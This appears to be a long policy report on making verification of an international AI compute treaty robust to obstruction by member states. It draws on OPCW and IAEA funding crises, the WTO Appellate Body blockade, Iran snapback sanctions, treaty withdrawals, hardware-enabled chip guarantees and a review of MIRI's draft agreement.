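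A warning came in 2021, when Russia refused to extend a smaller OSCE mission at two Russian border crossings. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the OSCE evacuated the larger mission's international staff. Russia then blocked the mission's renewal, the mandate lapsed on 31 March, and the OSCE announced four weeks later that it would close the mission. War had already stopped most of the monitoring, as it later did in Iran. The lost vote therefore contributed less to the end of monitoring than in North Korea's case, but it did remove the mission's right to return.

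It also left local staff exposed. In April 2022 the authorities in Russian-held Donetsk and Luhansk detained three Ukrainians who had worked for the mission, and courts there later sentenced them to 13 or 14 years in prison. A charter should say that staff immunity and the protection of records and equipment continue after a mandate ends. That may not stop a hostile government, but the government could no longer argue that the protection expired with the mission.

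The OSCE had one useful procedure that did not need Russia's consent. Under the Moscow Mechanism, which its members agreed to in 1991, ten states can send experts to examine a human rights problem in another member state. In March 2022, 45 states used it with Ukraine's support. The experts reported within weeks, although Russia refused to cooperate. They could not replace hundreds of monitors on the ground, but they had a legal standing that the MSMT lacks, because Moscow had accepted the procedure in advance.

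### Mandates that end only by decision

The simplest protection is a monitoring mandate with no end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, so governments that disliked the OPCW's power to name attackers in Syria could not rely on its mandate expiring. An AI charter could also have unlimited duration and let members end monitoring only by a two-thirds vote.

There are good arguments against a permanent mandate. Governments are slower to sign one, and a badly run inspectorate would be hard to close. A state that cannot let the mandate expire may instead stop paying or leave the treaty. If the mandate lapses anyway, the charter should let willing members keep running the inspectorate with the same staff, sensors and archive. They could then resume monitoring in days, under a procedure that every member had accepted when it joined.

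An expiry date can still be worth having if the treaty would fail without one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untested treaty. The negotiators settled on an initial 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let it lapse. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, after the nuclear powers had made new promises on disarmament. The expiry date gave states without nuclear weapons a chance to bargain without allowing any single state to end the treaty.

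In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty. Some senators might accept limits on American training runs for ten years but not permanently, especially since a FLOP threshold could stop being useful within four to eight years. Negotiators could set an expiry date for the limits but not for the duty to declare chips and admit inspectors. If the limits lapsed, members would still know how much computing power each of them had, which would make it easier to agree on new limits.

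Short terms also suit exceptional powers, such as a special inspection regime for one country, because members may reasonably want to check that the reason for them still exists. The renewal vote should come at least a year before the powers expire, so that one failed vote does not force inspectors to leave the site. The powers could also be extended automatically while a case is open. The secretariat might be tempted to open cases to prolong its powers, so the charter should allow only one such extension, of perhaps six months.

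### Who pays, and how late

Verification bodies are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which members owe under the treaty, and voluntary contributions, which donors usually give for a specified purpose. The OPCW (2025) sets assessed contributions by the UN's scale, which depends mostly on national income, and adjusts for differences between its membership and the UN's.

The OPCW is now short of money and time. On 23 November 2026 its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). By October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million share. If it has paid nothing since, it owes €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall that TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting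 December 1* (2026) reported.

The organisation had already spent its €8 million reserve, about 35 days of its budget. A year earlier, its members had noted in a decision how heavily the secretariat was relying on that fund (OPCW, 2025). Dallafior ordered a pause in operations from 1 December, including deployments to Syria. She said planned operations would stop from 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon (Kommersant, *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, 2026). Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both earmarked the money for particular funds, so it cannot cover general running costs (El Balad, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*, 2026).

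The IAEA has come close to the same point more than once. In September 2023 Grossi warned that it might have to stop work within a month, with about €220 million unpaid, according to *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor* (2023). In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented. A month later the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). It was still inspecting in the autumn, but such a crisis takes up management time and delays planned work even when the money eventually comes.

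The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both increasingly pay late. John Carlson and John Tilemann, two former Australian officials, call this "bullying behaviour" in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Some of the American delay is habit. For decades, Washington has paid many international bodies from the budget year that begins in October, when the bill is already nine months old. The Trump administration has also withheld money from UN bodies while demanding reforms. Neither explanation involves an objection to inspecting chemical plants or reactors. In 2018, Russia and its partners openly opposed the OPCW's mandate but failed to stop its budget. The United States supported that mandate, yet it has now halted much of the work by not paying.

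The two-year rule on arrears and votes at the IAEA and the OPCW puts little pressure on a large contributor, which can always pay a year late, keep its vote and leave the organisation permanently short of money. Some organisations add milder pressure. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges interest of 3% a year from the fourth month and 6% from the seventh. The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation, publishes a list of who has paid, and its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) showed in July that China had paid only part of its dues. These measures may prompt a finance ministry that has forgotten a bill, but a government that is withholding money deliberately will probably ignore them.

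### Budgets that roll over and reserves that last

A budget can fail because members do not approve it or because they approve it and do not pay. An automatic rollover addresses the first problem by continuing last year's budget if the board misses the deadline. The OSCE has worked this way since its members failed to agree on a budget for 2022, with monthly allotments based on the €138 million budget for 2021. The organisation survived, but inflation reduced what the money could buy. At 3% inflation, a frozen budget loses about 11% of its value in four years, and a compute inspectorate's budget would fall even further short if the number of chips kept rising. The rollover should therefore grow with prices and with the number of registered chips.

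Some members will object that this takes away their best way to force a wasteful secretariat to reform. The charter could partly address that objection by requiring an independent audit each year and letting a two-thirds majority cut the budget at any time.

Unpaid dues call for a reserve. Its size depends on who might withhold money and for how long:

reserve needed = annual budget × share owed by those members × years of delay

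If two states owed 45% of the annual budget between them and both paid a year late, the reserve would have to cover that 45%. The OPCW's reserve equals about 10% of its annual budget. Capping each member's share at 15% would cut the reserve needed to cover the two states to 30%, but it would give a discount to the two states with the most chips and make everyone else pay more. It might be better for each member to deposit a year's dues when it joins, so that a state that stopped paying would use up its own deposit first. Legislatures will dislike paying twice in the first year, and a government could treat the deposit as a reason to skip its next bill, so the charter should require members to refill their deposits before they can vote on the budget.

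The charter should also forbid rules that make a shortage worse. Until June 2026, for example, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if they had never paid it in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

Chipmakers could pay part of the cost directly. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills already collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. A levy of $20 on each of ten million H100-equivalents would raise $200 million, about twice the OPCW's budget, and add less than 0.1% to the price of a $30,000 chip. The levy should supplement the dues rather than replace them, because a government could order its companies not to pay and because inspectors should not benefit from higher chip sales.

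If the reserve runs out, a compute inspectorate can fall back only on voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann warn that these can give donors too much influence and weaken an agency's neutrality. A government could, for example, pay only for extra inspections of its rival. Emergency contributions should therefore go into a single pool that donors cannot earmark. The secretariat should spend this money first on sensors and record-keeping, because recording how chips are used cannot wait until the dues arrive. It can postpone other work, such as training courses.

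### How the United States emptied the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body was the WTO's highest court for trade disputes. Its seven members could each serve up to two four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. Governments appoint members by consensus. The treaty says they "shall" fill vacancies as they arise, but it does not say what happens if they don't.

In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, because it disliked decisions he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration refused to let the selection of any new members begin. As terms ended, the body shrank to one member in December 2019, too few to hear a new case. The last member's term ended a year later. The Biden administration kept up the block. By early 2025 some 130 governments had asked more than 80 times to start filling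 the seats, and the United States had refused each time.

The United States objected on legal grounds, saying that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines, treated its past rulings as binding and created duties that governments had never accepted. Other members shared some of these concerns, and in 2019 a New Zealand ambassador drafted reforms to address them, but the United States considered the reforms inadequate. Some lawyers argued that the other members could have outvoted the United States under the WTO's general rules. Nobody tried, probably because they feared that the United States would leave the WTO.

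The same treaty has a much better rule for the panels that hear disputes first. If the parties cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them. Panels therefore kept working while the appeals body had no members.

### Keeping posts filled

An AI charter could combine two defaults. Officials would stay until their successors took office, as judges at the International Court of Justice do. If the board had not chosen a successor within six months, an outsider such as the UN secretary-general would pick one from a list that members had approved in advance.

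The first default has a drawback that also appeared in the WTO dispute, where the United States complained, among other things, that Appellate Body members kept deciding cases after their terms had ended. An official who stays on has a weaker claim to speak for the membership, and governments that like the incumbent have a reason to block any replacement. A limit of one extra year would reduce both problems, provided the list is ready.

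Members can also remove a director-general too easily. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first head, and a special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The charter should list the grounds for removal and require an independent hearing before any vote.

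Inspectors also need protection from removal by the states they inspect. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. States have some reason to want the right to reject inspectors, since an inspector may be a spy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to reject names on the list of inspectors, and those it does not reject count as accepted. A compute treaty could add a cap on rejections, so that a state could refuse some inspectors but not all of them.

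If appointments fail anyway, willing members can build a substitute, as some WTO members did in April 2020. The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed that a pool of ten arbitrators would hear appeals in disputes among them. By mid-2025, 57 of the WTO's 166 members had joined, counting each EU country. The arrangement rests on an article of the existing treaty that lets any two members settle a dispute by arbitration, so its rulings have force within the WTO. In 2022, arbitrators decided a case about Colombian duties on frozen fries, and in 2025 they ruled largely for the European Union in a patent dispute with China.

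China's participation is encouraging for AI, since it accepted binding appeals even though the United States stayed out. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a losing state outside it can still appeal to the empty Appellate Body, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on exporting nickel ore. A similar arrangement for compute could keep inspections and appeals going among its members. It would have no right to enter data centres in a country that declined to join, so it would work best if all members had agreed to it in the original treaty, before they knew which cases might go against them.

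## Planning for blocked enforcement and for withdrawal

An inspectorate with secure funding and staff can still issue a finding that leads to no penalty. An ally of the accused state may veto the penalty, or the accused state may leave the treaty before anyone acts. A charter cannot prevent a veto or a withdrawal, but it can limit the damage.

### From finding to penalty

Most verification bodies have little power to punish. They refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to apply an arms embargo, an asset freeze or other penalties. A permanent member that protects the accused can veto these penalties however good the evidence is, so the IAEA's referral of Iran in September 2026 was unlikely to lead to any.

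A permanent member of the Security Council may not need to cast its veto to protect a country from penalties. When the IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, the Council asked the country to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but attached no penalties, and China abstained. The IAEA reported North Korea again in February 2003. China opposed any action, and the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear program until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

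The IAEA's board has some penalties of its own, but they only work on a state that values what it would lose. The board can cut off technical help, ask for equipment back, and recommend that the General Conference suspend a state's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds majority. In June 1994 the board stopped most of the agency's assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

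### How snapback turned the veto around

Snapback is a rule that restores suspended penalties unless a vote stops them. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, contained the best-known example. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions on Iran without asking Russia and China. According to the text published by the United Nations, the procedure had four steps:

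1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The states entitled to do this were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Iran itself.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the notifying state reports within the 30 days that the problem is resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.
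4. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the resolution, six older sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The resolution would have kept the sanctions lifted, so a Russian veto would have brought them back. To pass, it needed nine votes and no permanent member against it. Any seven members could therefore restore the sanctions by withholding support, and Britain, France or the United States could each do so alone with a veto.

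That allowed a single permanent member to report a breach, veto continued relief and restore sanctions against the wishes of the other fourteen members, without an independent body confirming the breach. The United States tried this in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The attempt failed because thirteen other members denied that the United States was still a participant entitled to start the procedure, and the Council's president took no action.

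### Snapback in August and September 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). The resolution, and with it the right to use snapback, would expire on 18 October. The three countries offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with the IAEA again, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations.

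The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The proposal was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the existing resolution by six months and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

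Russia refused to accept the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its representative told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. *Statement by Permanent Representative of Russia to the International Organizations in Vienna* (Ulyanov, 2025) had already set out much of the reasoning, arguing that the Americans had wrecked the deal and that the Europeans had kept restrictions they were supposed to lift in October 2023. In Russia's view, governments that had broken the deal could not use its penalties. Britain replied that the resolution required only a participant's notification.

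The text supports Britain's position. It doesn't make a state's right to trigger snapback depend on that state's own conduct, and it only "encourages" participants to try the deal's dispute procedure first. Russia's complaint is more persuasive as a point about fairness, since Iran lost much of the trade it had been promised after Washington left the deal. But if a state lost its right to use snapback whenever someone accused it of a breach, the accused state could always block the procedure by making a counter-accusation.

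### A committee without a chair or experts

The UN secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force. It also restored the website and sanctions list of the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee is supposed to oversee the sanctions, and a panel of experts is supposed to help by investigating violations. The committee could not do this work in 2026 because its chair and the experts needed Russian and Chinese approval.

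The Security Council's fifteen members must all agree on the chairs of its committees and working groups as a single package. Russia and China rejected any package that included the 1737 Committee, and the Western permanent members rejected any that left it out. As a result, none of these bodies had a chair. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls this the longest such gap since records of these appointments began in 1979.

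As a compromise, Colombia proposed that the fifteen members agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, which would then meet and appoint that person. A separate notice would list the chairs of all the other bodies. The Western powers accepted this separation, which they had long opposed, but Russia and China did not accept the plan, apparently because even one meeting would have implied that the committee existed.

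Meanwhile, whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency did the committees' urgent work. China would not circulate the Iran committee's report during its month, so Colombia circulated it in June. Unrelated work was also delayed, with the working group on children and armed conflict falling behind on seven country reports. In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 protested publicly. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that Russia was retaliating for snapback (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

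A Security Council majority could still hold meetings, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Russia and China objected to Council meetings on Iran in March, June and October 2026 and lost by 11 votes to 2 each time, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (United Nations) reports the March vote, and *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports the October vote.

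The UN expert panel on Iran sanctions never started work. Diplomats told The National that the secretariat proposed eight members in April and that Russia and China rejected them all (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September, nine days before the panel's mandate was due to end, the two countries vetoed its renewal (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Britain's ambassador, MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bind every state (*Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). The United States now wants an independent panel of several countries to monitor the sanctions (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests the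 coalition that tracks North Korean sanctions as a possible model.

### Giving restored penalties an administrator

Snapback worked as its drafters intended in the vote, and the sanctions on Iran returned over the objections of two permanent members. But those members then acted as if the sanctions had not returned. No voting rule can force a government to recognise a result, and an arms embargo on Iran achieves much less if Russia ignores it.

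The drafters could still have prevented some of the damage. They made the return of the penalties automatic but left the appointments needed to administer them to consensus. An AI charter could have the permanent secretariat administer restored penalties without a new mandate. If a committee is necessary, members could fill its chair by rotation or by lot, two of the options that Security Council Report discusses for the Council. Members should also make each appointment separately, so that a dispute over one country does not leave every other committee without a chair.

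The charter could also send disputes about the trigger to a legal panel, which would rule within the 30 days on whether the notifying state was entitled to act. Russia might have ignored such a ruling in 2025, but other governments could have relied on it rather than on their own reading of the text. Requiring a second state to join the notification, or the secretariat to support it with a finding, would make a government less likely to use snapback for unrelated reasons.

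The choice of penalty matters as much. A chip embargo needs cooperation only from countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so it could work even if most of the world refused to recognise it. It would be less useful against a state that makes its own chips.

Two features of the Iran case would be hard to reproduce. The Security Council had adopted the six older resolutions between 2006 and 2010, with Russian and Chinese support, so there were already penalties to restore. Members of a new AI treaty would have to agree on penalties when they signed and suspend them immediately. Iran also had no veto, whereas the United States and China would be agreeing to snapback against themselves. They might accept a milder form in which, if one side breaks a limit, the other no longer has to observe it.

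Restoring a penalty can also end the cooperation it was meant to protect. Resolution 2231 noted Iran's warning that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop carrying out the nuclear deal, and the dispute over snapback later helped end the Cairo arrangement on inspections. An AI treaty should therefore separate the duty to admit monitors from the agreement on limits and penalties, so that neither side can claim that the end of one releases it from the other.

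### How governments leave treaties

States that expect penalties can also withdraw. Most arms control treaties allow this with a few months' notice if a government decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

| Agreement | Notice | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | The standard safeguards agreement ends with membership |
| New START | 3 months | Nothing |
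| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Duties under other law, such as the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons |
| International Criminal Court statute | 1 year | Cooperation in cases already open |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 1 year | Protection of existing investments for 20 years |

North Korea got around even the short notice period. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. It argued that it had only one day of notice left to give, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Many governments thought it had to give a new three months' notice, but the treaty's members never settled the question. The answer would have made little practical difference, because North Korea had already sent the inspectors home the previous December. A notice period helps the other members only if monitoring continues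 until it ends.

Russia stopped inspections under New START without withdrawing from the treaty. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no suspension clause. Russia promised to stay within the limits on warheads but stopped sharing data about its arsenal. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. The limits remained in force for nearly three years, but each country had to use its own satellites and intelligence to check the other's compliance. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021.

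Some duties survive withdrawal. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019 while the court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The court kept its authority over crimes committed before that date. Six years later, under a different president, Philippine police arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. The arrest depended on a change in domestic politics, as disclosure did in Syria, but the court would have had no case if its authority over the earlier crimes had ended with the withdrawal.

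Suppliers sometimes reserve the right to take goods back. US law requires most US nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States do so if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. This right is hard to use because a reactor that has run for ten years is radioactive and fixed to the ground. AI chips are much easier to ship but also easier to hide.

### Exit terms for a compute treaty

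A state with a million H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run within days of withdrawing, so no realistic notice period would delay the run for long. The notice period gives other members time to negotiate, check what the state has been doing and prepare their response.

A compute treaty could allow a withdrawing state to stop observing the limits after three months but require it to keep declaring chips and admitting inspectors for a year. Governments worried about a rival's progress would find that easier to accept than a full year under the limits. The treaty should treat any suspension as notice of withdrawal. Penalties should start on the day monitoring stops, since North Korea and Russia both ended inspections before their treaties ended. After a state exits, inspectors should keep access to logs and chip registers from its years of membership, and any unfinished investigation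 should stay open.

A departing government may break all these promises, and strict exit terms may also discourage states from joining. But the terms give the remaining members an agreed date on which to act and make it harder for a state protecting that government to argue that nothing has happened yet.

### Chip supply as a reward for verification

A supplier can act without the Security Council by selling chips only to countries that accept monitoring. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could permit larger sales to less trusted countries if the data centres there used secure hardware that others could verify. Buyers would get computing power they could not otherwise have, and would risk losing later deliveries if they obstructed inspectors.

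Resolution 2231 provides a precedent for approving sales. States applied to the Council to sell Iran certain nuclear goods, and a joint commission of the nuclear deal's participants had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, to make a recommendation. If it recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. For some nuclear projects, sellers also had to secure a right to check where and how Iran used the goods. An AI body could similarly approve chip shipments by default when the buyer's register was in order.

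There is slight evidence that foreign fuel supply helps inspectors keep access. The Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, stayed open to them, and A News reported that Iran was helping in October 2026 to arrange the delivery of equipment to check spent fuel there. But the plant's Russian staff and lighter damage could also explain the access.

The leverage can run out, as it did with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States and its partners promised two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. They stopped the oil in November 2002, after accusing North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month. If the oil had been cut in stages, North Korea would still have had deliveries to lose by expelling them.

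An embargo also works slowly. If a state receives no new chips while everyone else doubles their computing power each year, its computing power relative to theirs falls to half in one year and a quarter in two. But every chip it already owns keeps running, so the state could complete many forbidden runs before the shortage limited it.

Buyers have their own reasons to distrust the arrangement. In January 2025 the United States announced worldwide chip export rules with security conditions for foreign data centres, and in May it said it would withdraw the rules. A supplier can also cut off deliveries over a trade dispute or a war unrelated to AI. Before joining, a buyer would probably want a guarantee that the supplier could stop shipments only after the secretariat had reported a breach or a loss of access.

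### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Petrie and colleagues propose building some verification into the hardware. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. The guarantee processor keeps signed receipts of the work, which other devices can add up. A developer could then prove that a model took less than a stated number of FLOP without revealing its code. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can disable the chip.

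The same processor could stop a training run that passed an agreed threshold. It could also require an operating licence that expires. This would solve part of the problem of returning supplied goods, because the chips would stop working when the licence ran out and nobody would have to ship them back.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same project, compares two kinds of treaty. In one, the chips only verify what states do, and members respond to a violation by dropping their own restraint. In the other, the chips enforce the rules, so a government that leaves the treaty cannot simply unlock its chips.

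*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a treaty relying on verification alone would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one state cheats under a verification treaty, the others can respond immediately. Under a treaty enforced by chips, a state might secretly learn to break the locks on its own hardware and then refuse to approve any change that would release everyone else's, leaving the others bound while it raced ahead.

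The argument depends partly on a simple model of two rival powers. The paper estimates that both would keep an agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, provided that winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance and the first to defect had at most a 75% chance of winning. The margin is thin. If the present balance is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, then:

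value of defecting = (1 − chance of catastrophe) × 0.75 × 1.5

This falls below 1 only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 11%. The threshold is lower if catastrophe is worse than losing, as it presumably is. But a government that thinks winning is worth twice the present balance would prefer the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 33%.

### Who holds the keys

The chips would accept a new rule only if enough governments signed it with their secret cryptographic keys. If *n* states hold keys and a change needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it, as in a board vote. The paper gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five keys and three signatures needed, two refusals still leave enough states to sign the change.

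| Decision | Signatures needed from 5 states | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | 3 | 3 |
| Change the rules | 4 | 2 |
| Change the rules | 5 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 3 | 3 |
| Renew one site's licence, if any state may do so | 1 | 5 |

If any three of the five states can approve a change, three allies could write a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one of the others. China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement if the United States and its allies held three of the keys. If all five must approve, no state can have a rule imposed on it, but any one of them can block every update.

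The paper's preferred design requires all the key-holders to sign changes and has each set of rules expire after a limited period, such as three months. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones. Without this option, the chips would lock when the rules expired, and any one state could threaten to shut down the others' data centres by refusing to sign.

Extending the existing rules during a deadlock keeps the training threshold fixed while better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models below it. One state could therefore weaken the treaty by doing nothing. The initial rules could prevent this by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule, timed by the chip's internal clock, so that nobody has to sign each reduction.

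If every change needs all five signatures, a state that has left the treaty can still veto new rules for the remaining four. The chips could let those four cancel its key, but four members could use that power to expel a state whose veto annoyed them. Requiring a 90-day delay and a ruling by the appeal panel that the state had left would make that power harder to abuse.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a signature from any one of several governments could be enough to license chips. This would prevent a supplier from switching off a customer's chips on its own, but it would also let a single government protect a violator by keeping its chips running. Drafters have to decide which risk worries them more, and buyers and sellers will usually disagree.

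### What hardware controls cannot yet do

Turning these proposals into hardware that rival governments could trust would probably take several years. Engineers would need to develop enclosures that resist attack by a state and ways to verify large jobs spread over many chips. Governments would have to inspect the designs and the factories. Most chips now in use lack these features, and even good versions of them would not show whether someone searching for a software flaw meant to fix it or exploit it.

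Distrust may slow adoption as much as engineering problems do. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such functions. The flexHEG design would be open for inspection, which should help, but inspecting the design would not prove that a factory had followed it.

A state with its own chip factories can also leave gradually by making chips without the controls. Suppose it produces 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. After six months it has 100,000, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in another 29 days. The other members would have about seven months to respond, but only if they could see what the factories were making. Inspectors therefore need access to chip factories as well as data centres, and that access should continue throughout the year after a state gives notice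 of withdrawal.

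## Testing a draft AI agreement against a hostile board member

Governments can fix a treaty's weak points much more easily before signing it than after one government has begun to exploit them. A reviewer can find them by imagining a board member that wants to stop the inspections and working out what the text would let it do.

### A review in four steps

1. Name the objector. Pick a real state and write down what it controls: its vote, its share of the budget, the chips on its territory and any inspectors it employs. A charter that could withstand a hostile Belgium might not withstand a hostile China.
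2. List every decision the objector can block. The voting rules are only a start, because other clauses may require the state's inspector to sign a form or its government to approve a list of names. A state that pays much of the budget can also block work by not paying.
3. Find the default rule for each decision. If nobody decides, the old arrangement may continue, a temporary one may lapse, or some activity may have to stop. Sometimes the text gives no answer. Note who bears the cost too, since a state has little reason to block a decision if its own data centres then have to shut down.
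4. Measure how long verification lasts. Count the days from the objection until inspectors lose continuity of knowledge about the declared chips.

The last step comes down to finding whichever support fails first:

time verification lasts = shortest of the times that legal authority, access, staff and money last

For example, suppose the objector pays half the budget and the body has a reserve like the OPCW's, worth about 35 days of spending. If the objector stops paying, the reserve can cover the missing half for about 70 days. After that, the body can't afford full verification, even if its mandate is permanent.

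These steps show what a member can do within the rules. A government can also break the rules, so the reviewer should ask what the other members would still know if it did, and what they could do about it.

### MIRI's draft and its two-member council

Few complete drafts are available to test. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains one and notes that such attempts were rare. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text, but for a joint project to build advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has much fuller rules for verification. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

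MIRI's draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Owners have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. MIRI admits that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, and calls many of the draft's numbers guesses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) envisages reaching the agreement in stages, starting with joint commitments and limited exchanges of information. The governance clauses are worth testing now, because Washington and Beijing would have to settle the same questions in any verified agreement.

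Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, sets the technical rules and coordinates monitoring. Every "proactive" council decision needs consensus, a term the article does not define. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

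| Decision | What happens if one power refuses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | No inspection | The accuser |
| New threshold or monitoring method | The old one stays | The inspectors, if it is out of date |
| Emergency threshold change | It lapses after 30 days | The inspectors |
| Finding of a violation | Apparently no finding | The accuser |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP | The run cannot start | The developer |
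| Transfer of chipmaking equipment | The transfer cannot go ahead | The buyer |
| Budget or new director-general | The text gives no fallback | The technical body |

The consensus requirement therefore restrains inspectors in some clauses and developers in others. Before a monitored training run can start, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing at the site. A hostile power could hold up its rival's runs by withholding approval, but the rival would presumably do the same. Such a deadlock does little harm in the view of authors who want to halt AI progress.

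Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that fewer governments must agree to change the rules. They also expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Because changes need consensus, neither power can loosen the limits alone under short-term pressure.

The four challenges below take China as the objector, but the United States would have the same powers.

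### A member calls a new monitoring method unlawful

Suppose the technical body wants to put recorders on the network links of large data centres, and China calls them unlawful. China's legal case is weak, because parties accept continuous on-site verification under Article VII, and the article's open-ended list of methods includes cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip controls and reruns of declared jobs. But China can still veto the recorders without giving a reason, in which case the existing methods stay in place.

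Another rule in Article VII could give China a reason not to use that veto. If the technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance, operators must power off the hardware, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that it is off. China might therefore lose the use of its own chips by refusing a better monitor. The IAEA has no comparable power, so a reactor can keep running while a government disputes the use of cameras.

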